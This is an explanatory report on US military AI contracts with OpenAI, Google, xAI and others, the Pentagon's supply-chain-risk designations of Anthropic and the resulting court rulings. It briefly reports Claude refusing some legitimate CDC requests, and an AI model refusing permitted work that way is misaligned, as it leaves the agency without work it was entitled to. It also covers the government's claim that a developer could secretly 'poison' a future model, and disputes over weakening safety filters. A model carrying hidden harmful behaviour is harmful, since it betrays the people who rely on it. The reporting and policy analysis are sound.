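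| Intelligence | No "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information | The Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes, an executive order and department directives |
| Domestic law enforcement | None, except where the law permits it | The Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other law |

"U.S. persons" is a legal term that covers citizens and permanent residents, among others.

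OpenAI said it also had protections outside these clauses. It would run the models only in the cloud and not on "edge devices" (hardware in the field, such as a drone). It kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, the technical safeguards it runs with a model, including programs called classifiers that check for forbidden uses. OpenAI said the classifiers would let it verify independently that nobody had crossed its red lines, and that it was not supplying models with the "guardrails off".

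The last protection was OpenAI's staff. The company said that engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government, and that its safety researchers would be "in the loop". In the contract document of 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, the engineers have the more practical job of helping government employees install and use the system. OpenAI may send them to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations in a region or field. One of these, Central Command, ran the bombing of Iran.

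An engineer inside a command would be well placed to notice misuse, but would also be there to make the system work for that command. It is not known whether anyone from OpenAI could stop an operation or report it outside the chain of command. The document's "System Oversight" section might cover this, but the government redacted all of it.

### The surveillance wording added in March

The surveillance clause in the first version covered only "private information". Axios' *Scoop* pointed out that this left out location records, browsing histories and financial details bought from data brokers. After a public backlash, Altman asked Emil Michael to rework the contract, and on 2 March OpenAI published two more sentences.

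Under the first addition to OpenAI's agreement, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the department says it understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal information it has bought. When Axios reported the change, OpenAI and the department had agreed on the wording but had not formally signed it. OpenAI says the additions are now part of the agreement, but no signed copy is public.

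OpenAI also said that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a further agreement. This promise does not appear in the contract language OpenAI published. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he doubted it was anywhere in the contract, because it would keep the tools away from analysts working on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

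### Do the clauses go further than the law?

Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) found that the published February clauses mostly refer to existing legal authorities. For example, the weapons clause prohibits the system from directing an autonomous weapon only where another rule already requires human control, so it doesn't create a human-control requirement of its own.

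Putting existing rules in a contract can still be useful, because a breach of the law would also be a breach of contract, which might give OpenAI grounds to end the agreement. OpenAI also says the contract refers to weapons and surveillance laws "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow them even if the government later loosened them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, OpenAI's national security lead said the company had intended this.

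*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) disputes this, citing 150 years of Supreme Court decisions. It argues that "lawful purposes" means purposes that are lawful when the customer acts, whatever the law was at signing. The published text supports OpenAI on one point, because the testing clause cites Directive 3000.09 by its 2023 date. But the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date, so if the Pentagon dropped a requirement for human control, the contract's limit would probably disappear too.

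A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The update was due in early September. Under OpenAI's interpretation, the 2023 testing rules still apply to its models whatever the new directive contains.

The same memorandum bans using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. That ban also depends on what the law already forbids, so it would not cover buying data lawfully.

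The March wording is OpenAI's best evidence that its terms restrict the Pentagon more than the law does. The government may lawfully buy Americans' location data, but the Pentagon has stated its understanding that it may not use OpenAI's system to track them with that data. If it used the system to follow particular Americans with data it had bought, OpenAI could plausibly claim a breach.

Critics think the wording leaves too much room for indirect collection of Americans' data, and they object mainly to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the qualifier was a "get out of jail free card". When an agency collects data on foreigners, it often collects Americans' data as well. Intelligence agencies call this "incidental collection", and the government has long maintained that it is legal.

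Carson objected to the word "surveillance", which the published text does not define. He doubted that the Pentagon would apply it to using a language model to compile dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases, which many people would consider the most worrying use.

When someone asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, Mulligan replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". Wyden told The Intercept that the Pentagon had done so for years. If OpenAI relied on Mulligan's understanding of the law when it negotiated the February text, that would explain the gap in the text.

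Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work on national security at the Justice Department, suggested that the confusion arose either because OpenAI knows its red lines are "fake" or because it and the Pentagon understand the contract differently. He said only publishing the contract would clear this up. The second explanation has some support. The University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026) notes that, while OpenAI was emphasising its restrictions, a State Department official wrote that the contract permitted "all lawful use".

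OpenAI's strongest argument in reply is about technology. If it really controls the safety stack, it can block a lawful request that crosses a red line without having to prove a breach of contract. Anthropic could not do this with Claude Gov, whose monitoring system could not block prompts. OpenAI made a general version of this comparison when it said that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies.

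That control may be hard to exercise against a customer with a right to all lawful uses. If a classifier blocked a legal operation during a war, the Pentagon could argue that OpenAI was withholding what it had agreed to supply. OpenAI would point to its "full discretion", but that phrase appears in its own explanation, not in the clauses it published. Altman told employees in March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cited.

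The cloud-only rule also offers some protection. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, presumably because the connection could fail in combat. But a model in a data centre could still select targets and send them to a drone that steers itself. The cloud-only rule would not prevent this, so the limit would again depend on the weapons clause.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Lawfare noted that in an other transaction agreement, such as OpenAI's, the parties negotiate even the procedure for disputes. The published extracts do not include a disputes clause, so outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI would enforce its red lines or what it could lose by trying.

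### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published a contract document that seemed to contradict OpenAI's assurances. The Pentagon had released it in a records lawsuit. Its label, P00003, marks it as a modification of the June 2025 agreement. The document required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates".

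A separate form signed by both sides shows that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of P00003 on 6 February 2026, the day of the signing. Together, the two documents suggest that OpenAI had promised the military a model that would rarely refuse requests. Three weeks later, OpenAI said publicly that it remained "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work.

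OpenAI denied making such a promise. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an early draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the signed agreement did not contain it.

The government's account changed several times:

1. The Intercept asked whether the document was the final agreement. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said that it was the signed and executed version.
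2. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
3. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael, said that the document might be a draft but that he was not sure what it was. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.
4. Days later, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, with no definite date.
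5. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

No corrected document was publicly known by early December 2026.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible. A draft and a final version of the same modification could easily carry the same number, so the signature form does not show which text OpenAI accepted. Still, The Intercept had asked only for final documents, none of those it received was marked as a draft, and the government's lawyer at first confirmed this one. Bliss's denial is also narrower than Evans's because it covers only "active" contracts, and the agreement of 27 February might have replaced the earlier text by then. The redactions in that agreement make it impossible to check whether it did.

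In both accounts, the Pentagon wanted the wording, since OpenAI says the department proposed it. The department's meaning is less certain. Khlaaf thought that "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards", but it could have meant something milder. Claude Gov also refuses less often than the public version of Claude, and intelligence analysts have good reasons to ask about things that would look alarming from a member of the public. The document does not specify which requests the models were supposed to stop refusing, so the wording could cover anything from helping to analyse a captured bomb manual to helping with any request at all.

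### xAI's agreement

xAI signed before OpenAI did. A defence official confirmed the deal to Axios, which reported on 23 February, in *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for Grok. Axios described Claude as the only model available until then in the military's most sensitive systems. Microsoft had already won approval to offer OpenAI's models at the highest classification level, but approval does not show that the military was using them there.

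The deal gave the Pentagon a possible substitute for Claude just as it was threatening to drop Anthropic. Axios was unable to establish whether Grok could fully replace Claude, and defence officials admitted that switching would be very difficult.

xAI did not comment. It has not published any clauses or red lines, and there is no sign that it asked for limits. It also seems to have been more willing than its rivals to work on weapons. According to Axios, it was the only leading AI developer to bid as a main contender in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI took a limited part, offering to turn spoken commands into digital instructions but not to control drones or select targets.

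### Google's agreement

Google amended its contract on 27 April 2026, while some of its researchers were protesting against the deal. A Pentagon official and Google confirmed the agreement to Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The agreement includes API access, which lets the military's software send requests directly to Google's models.

The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms of Google's agreement. The Jerusalem Post carried a summary by Reuters, which could not verify the report. According to that summary, the contract says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement also gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters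 when the government asks.

If the report is accurate, the limits are weak. "Should not" is usually weaker than "shall not" in a contract, and the text does not define "appropriate". The phrase about human oversight might apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the wording would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as a person supervised it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

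The reported wording of Google's contract is clearer than OpenAI's about target selection. It expressly counts this as part of autonomous weapons, which would cover a cloud model that picks targets for a drone. But Google appears to have given up control over its own safeguards, while OpenAI says it kept control over its own. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described Google's contract as more permissive than OpenAI's for this reason.

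Google told Axios that it remained committed to the "consensus" that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. Fortune (2026) reported that Google also told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement for classified use | 27 February 2026 | 27 April 2026 | By 23 February 2026 |
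| "All lawful uses" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance | None known |
| Limit on autonomous weapons | Only where other rules require human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate oversight | None known |
| Control of safety settings | OpenAI, by its own account | Google must help change them on request | Unknown |
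| Evidence for the terms | Extracts published by the company | Press report that Reuters could not verify | Confirmation by a defence official |

The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google and xAI documents it received. This is weak evidence that their agreements lack one, because the government had not yet released either company's classified-network agreement.

### Eight suppliers by May

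On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that seven companies would put their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Oracle joined a few hours later, and the official page now lists eight. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had taken over xAI in February. Reflection is a start-up backed by Nvidia.

The approval covers Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts. The department did not say when the models would be available or what it would pay.

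According to the announcement, the companies' technology was for "lawful operational use". Fortune reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to OpenAI's and xAI's. Some of these companies mainly supply chips or cloud computing, so they give up less by agreeing than a developer with its own usage policy does.

Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", a clear reference to Anthropic. He had therefore looked for several suppliers, including some with open models. A military that can download a model and run it on its own computers no longer needs the developer's cooperation, and the developer cannot monitor the model or switch it off. Having more suppliers also gives each company less bargaining power. In February the Pentagon could not easily replace a developer that insisted on its own limits, but by May it had several alternatives.

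## Why did Anthropic's agreement end, and what did the courts decide?

The Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic because the company would not let it use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It also designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain under two different laws. One federal court struck down the first designation in August 2026, and another upheld the second in September. No public document shows when or how the $200 million agreement itself ended.

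### How the talks broke down

The dispute that pushed Claude off classified networks began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the department started discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform. The department told Anthropic that it would first have to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the undisputed facts in the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, the bans that already applied when the military used Claude through contractors.

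Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The court described these private talks as respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if they could not agree. The public argument was much rougher, and Anthropic says in its complaint that the department called Amodei a "liar" with a "God-complex".

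Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security. Using the Act would have implied that the military needed Claude, even though he was also threatening to label its maker a risk.

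Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

### The president's order and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But departments that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period.

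A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped an airline that carries troops from using Claude to answer passengers' emails. Yet Anthropic had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

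The formal paperwork came the following week. Anthropic received notice on 4 March of determinations dated the day before, under two statutes:

- **Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code** lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons.
- **Section 4713 of title 41** is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hegseth used it to determine that buying AI goods or services from Anthropic was a national security risk, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

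On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still trying to reach a deal and emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier, he had written the memo that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat".

On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by about 1 September. The ban also applied to defence companies' contracts with the department.

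### When did the $200 million agreement end?

Accounts conflict on what happened to Anthropic's contracts. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online archive of court cases, says the department cancelled them after the March notice. Anthropic's complaint of 9 March said its federal contracts were "already being canceled", but did not name any in that passage. In late April the law firm Jones Walker wrote that the Pentagon was going ahead with cancellations.

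The government later gave the California court a different account, arguing against an injunction partly on the ground that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Judge Rita Lin attributed this to her own temporary order, which had restored the earlier position. The government knows its own contracts best, so its statement is probably more reliable than the summaries. If it was accurate, agreement HQ0883-25-9-0014 was still formally in force in the summer of 2026. But the ruling does not mention that agreement by number, and the public spending record is too old to confirm its status.

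The department may not have needed to terminate Anthropic's agreement. It had no obligation to add money, so it could stop assigning work and let the agreement expire in July 2027.

On 5 October 2026, about a month after the 180-day deadline, BBC News reported that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". The department had also removed them from Palantir's Maven Smart System.

The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, may be an exception. The August ruling cites news reports from around April that the agency had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. It is unclear whether the Pentagon's statement covers the NSA.

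### What each side argued

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. The company had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and did not believe the model was reliable enough for it, given that a mistake could kill the wrong people. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations.

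Anthropic's objection to surveillance was also partly technical. It warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the company also objected on principle, because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It told the court that removing the two limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Better testing might one day have resolved its objection to autonomous weapons, but it would not have made mass surveillance acceptable to Anthropic.

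The Pentagon objected that a supplier with its own list of banned uses could veto commanders' lawful decisions. Michael's four-page memo of 2 March was the government's entire written rationale for the section 3252 designation. In it, he argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change the model's behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its limits.

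The government based its distrust on Anthropic's negotiating position and public statements, and on three episodes:

- At a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans, according to Michael. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions.
- An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei confirmed to the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.
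- In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

The Pentagon's most practical complaint comes from the first episode. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, since an exception would have allowed a use the contract otherwise banned. But an officer who needs that exception during an attack does not have time to reach the company by phone.

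The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology can create a risk even if the supplier has no intention of sabotage. This is a good reason for the military to prefer another supplier. But it is a weaker reason to label a company a security threat, because the department can read the conditions in a contract before it signs.

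### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in the Northern District of California on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation (Lin, 2026). She wrote that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers by lawful means. She maintained this position in her final ruling on 27 August, in which she found that the government had broken the law in several ways.

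Lin found first that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, in violation of the First Amendment. In his post, Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have reached the same judgement if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying so publicly. Lin rejected this argument because the Pentagon had worked under the two bans for years without raising a security concern, then punished the company a day after Amodei's public refusal.

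The Fifth Amendment claim concerned fair procedure, because the government gave Anthropic no notice of the evidence against it and no chance to reply before acting. Lin thought a reply would have mattered because the memo was wrong about the technology. Once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. Updating it requires installing a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first.

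In court, the government stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. It argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future model by building in harmful behaviour before delivery. Lin found that many other defence technology suppliers could do the same. Anthropic differed from them in that it had asked questions and publicly defended its terms.

She also found that the designation did not fit section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. In her reading, Congress was worried about hidden attacks, such as malicious code in a component, not about a company that openly insists on a contract term.

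The department had also skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained only a standard sentence that none were available. The department's rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. His memo was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

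The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from doing other business with Anthropic, but he had never withdrawn the ban. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's measures, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

Anthropic lost some of its claims. Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she dismissed claims against some agencies that had taken no final action.

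### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

Anthropic filed its second case in the federal appeals court in Washington on the same day as its California case. Companies that challenge an exclusion under the 2018 Act must go directly to the Washington court, Lawfare explained.

The appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during the war with Iran.

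The final ruling came on 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 Act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reported that the majority found the department had enough grounds to see a national security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the phrase "ample support" for this finding.

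At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Katsas said there was still a concern that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin later treated this as irrelevant because it is true of all such models. But a court that asks only whether the secretary could reasonably worry about Claude need not find that Claude is worse than its rivals.

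Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and the Clearinghouse reports that her disagreement concerned the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

### Why the two courts disagreed

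The courts differed partly because they were judging different decisions under different laws. After Lin's ruling, the government told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", so her decision could not settle the second case, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Section 3252 requires a risk from an "adversary", while section 4713 covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so section 4713 is easier to apply to an American company.

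Lin was also judging much harsher measures than the D.C. Circuit was. One was an order to every federal agency, including those with no role in national security. Another was a ban on private business, and the government could not defend that ban. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is closer to an ordinary choice of supplier.

These differences do not explain everything, because Anthropic made First and Fifth Amendment claims in both courts. Both designations came from the same failed negotiation, and Hegseth made them on the same day. Lin examined the government's motives closely and found its security rationale was a pretext. The D.C. Circuit majority deferred more to the secretary's judgement of whether a supplier was safe to rely on. If judges defer that far, a company will struggle to prove retaliation whenever the government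 can also point to a plausible security concern.

### What remains in force

| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Final ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon |
| Effect | Designation blocked, along with Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings and most agencies' orders to stop using Claude | Designation stands |
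| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Contractors can still use Claude for other work. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, could use it to design a passenger jet. Civilian agencies can also keep buying it.

MeriTalk described Lin's order as a permanent block, but a higher court could still overturn it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely. The government had already appealed her temporary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

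On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November and recorded no settlement. The designation has applied throughout because the court refused to suspend it in April.

### What the rulings mean for limits in a defence contract

Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to accept a supplier's limits. Lin said explicitly that the department may choose its AI supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. A developer can negotiate a ban on mass surveillance, but the ban no longer protects anyone once the department replaces that developer with one whose contract has no such ban.

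Under Lin's reasoning, a developer that refuses a contract term risks losing that contract but not its other business, whereas under the D.C. Circuit's ruling it also risks exclusion from every contractor's work for the Pentagon. Anthropic stood to lose far more from that exclusion than the $2 million committed under its own agreement. It estimated that the government's measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%. A smaller company that depends on such clients might decide it cannot afford to refuse.

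The case also suggests that developers should be careful about offering exceptions. Anthropic's proposal for real-time calls let the Pentagon argue that the company wanted a say in operations. A contract could instead define the exceptions in advance, or let a named official approve them and tell the developer later. Either approach would give the developer less control, but commanders would not have to wait for its permission.

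Anthropic's best defence in California was that it could not interfere with Claude once the military was using it, which also meant that it could not enforce its bans. Technical controls that block forbidden uses are more effective, but they also give the developer the power to interfere that Michael's memo warned about. OpenAI says it kept that kind of control over its safeguards in the deal it signed on the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement, so technical control alone evidently does not make a supplier unacceptable.

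## What became public, how, and what is still withheld?

Most of the contract text now public came out because The Intercept sued the Pentagon for it. Information about limits on military use comes mainly from extracts that OpenAI published and from Anthropic's lawsuits. No unredacted copy of the four agreements is known to be public, and several important terms are missing for all four companies.

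### Official notices and spending records

The Pentagon's daily contract bulletins were the first source to appear and are still the best one for the original sums. Each entry also gives a place of work, mainly the Washington area, and a one-sentence description of the purpose. The Department of Defense's three entries of 14 July 2025 contain the same error, "in across warfighting and enterprise domains", so someone evidently pasted one description into all three. The entries do not distinguish Google's work from xAI's.

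Later announcements were hardly more specific. When the Pentagon named the companies cleared for classified networks in May 2026, it was unclear which products the contracts covered (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Nvidia, for example, is best known for chips but also releases open language models. A contract for a language model raises many more questions about what the model may refuse to do than a contract for chips does.

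The spending databases have gaps and errors. According to Poulson, the main procurement database still contains artificial subcontract entries, inserted by exploiting a weakness in how it handles identities. Poulson also notes that OpenAI's agreement with Cyber Command, which went unnoticed for months, was already active when OpenAI published its extra surveillance wording on 2 March 2026. Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member, used to lead both Cyber Command and the NSA. People trying to judge OpenAI's assurances about intelligence agencies did not know about a relevant contract, although none of this suggests that OpenAI broke a promise, since the agreement was for AI training.

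### Company statements and leaks

Companies choose what to publish, and their summaries can overstate the limits in a contract. Sam Altman said on 27 February that OpenAI's deal required "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). The clause OpenAI published the next day is narrower, requiring human control only where another rule already does. Readers could compare the two only because OpenAI released the wording.

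Tech Policy Press, a site that covers technology policy, credited OpenAI with releasing more terms on 2 March but argued that the public needed more information before it could trust the safeguards. The site asked how the administration could accept the same restrictions from OpenAI, with stronger tools to enforce them, after attacking Anthropic's as an attempt to "seize veto power" over military operations. The full contract would help show whether OpenAI's limits were weaker than the company suggested or the Pentagon's real objection to Anthropic was about something else.

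Google and xAI have published no clauses, so the public knows their classified-network terms only from press reports. Outsiders cannot check whether the leaked terms are accurate or complete.

Journalists have been more useful on how the military uses the models, which a contract would not necessarily show. The clearest example is The Wall Street Journal's report that Central Command used Claude to identify targets in Iran.

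### Court filings

Anthropic's lawsuits made more of the government's reasoning public than any other source did. They revealed Emil Michael's memo, details of Michael's emails with Dario Amodei, and technical facts about Claude Gov that the government did not dispute. Statements in court are usually more reliable than press releases because the other side can challenge them before a judge.

The lawsuits revealed much less about the $200 million agreement. Lawfare's summary of the complaint lists five counts, on retaliation, the designation procedure, and other agencies' contract cancellations. None is a claim that the Pentagon breached the agreement, so the judge did not need to interpret its terms.

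The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* reported that the 2025 contract set out the use of Anthropic's technology in classified systems. The contract papers suggest that it did not. According to The Intercept, a follow-up deal that Anthropic refused to sign covered classified deployment. Claude had reached classified networks separately, through Palantir. Even a short summary of each agreement, published by the Pentagon in 2025, would have made this mistake easy to avoid.

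### The Intercept's records lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records. An agency can withhold certain kinds of information, including classified material and confidential business information, and the requester can challenge that decision in court.

The Intercept and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) together asked the Pentagon for only the final, signed contract documents. The lawsuit that followed produced more than 400 pages covering the four companies' original agreements and later amendments. The Intercept published its findings on 8 September 2026 and linked to the documents on LASST's website.

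The government had blacked out large parts of them, including the descriptions of later deliverables, on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

The release includes the February agreement that put OpenAI's models on classified networks, but nothing equivalent for the other companies. In September The Intercept was still waiting for those documents and for the correct version of P00003, the OpenAI amendment at the centre of the dispute over refusals. No further release from the case was publicly known by early December 2026.

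The mix-up over P00003 casts some doubt on the other pages. If it was a draft, as OpenAI and the Pentagon say, the release may contain other drafts, although The Intercept found none marked as such. Wording that appears in all four agreements, such as the information-sharing provision, is less likely to come from a draft, because officials would have had to make the same mistake four times.

The release was quick by the Pentagon's standards. The Intercept published the OpenAI agreement just over six months after its date, while the department's oldest pending FOIA request is nearly 4,400 days (about 12 years) old, according to Lauren Harper, who works on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Harper therefore thinks Hegseth's Pentagon is making a bad-faith show of openness when it tells journalists to "just file" a FOIA request.

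Other requesters have received less. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid more than $100,000 to a company that supplies generative AI to other parts of the military. When 404 Media asked what the research was for, the laboratory sent many fully blacked-out pages, the site reported in *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*.

Judges can demand better reasons for withholding records, but this does not always lead to disclosure. In 2024 a federal judge in Washington considered the Pentagon's decision to withhold 5,000 pages on its use of AI from a journalist. The department cited an exemption for critical infrastructure, but the judge found that it had not adequately explained how the exemption applied, according to Law360's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024). The judge ruled for neither side and left both free to try again.

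In a newer case, the Democracy Defenders Fund, a legal group, sued the Pentagon on behalf of The War Horse, a nonprofit news organization, for records of how senior military officials use generative AI. It announced the suit in *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026). The records could show what officials ask the models to do, which even an unredacted contract might not.

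### What members of Congress asked

Most of the known questions from Congress concern xAI. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon for the company's full scope of work and how its contract differed from the other three. She also asked how far the department would use Grok and "who will be held accountable for any program failures", according to her office. The Intercept's documents later showed that much of the contract wording is the same for all four companies, but they do not show who is accountable for failures.

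Senator Jon Ossoff and other signatories wrote to Hegseth on 9 February 2026, after Hegseth announced that Grok would join Google's model on the Pentagon's network. In the letter, which the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published, they objected that Grok had reportedly promoted Holocaust denial, spread racist ideas and generated deepfake pornography of children.

Warren wrote again in March, after xAI had agreed to put Grok on classified systems. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), she gave the department until 30 March to provide:

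- a copy of its agreement with xAI
- all its communications with the company about that agreement
- an explanation of the safeguards against cyberattacks and leaks of classified data
- an answer on whether it had required xAI to fix Grok's security and safety problems

The letter from Senator Warren's office cited an estimate that Grok had produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. It also cited a report that someone had resigned, partly over concerns that "safety and governance had become an afterthought" in the Pentagon's push to expand AI.

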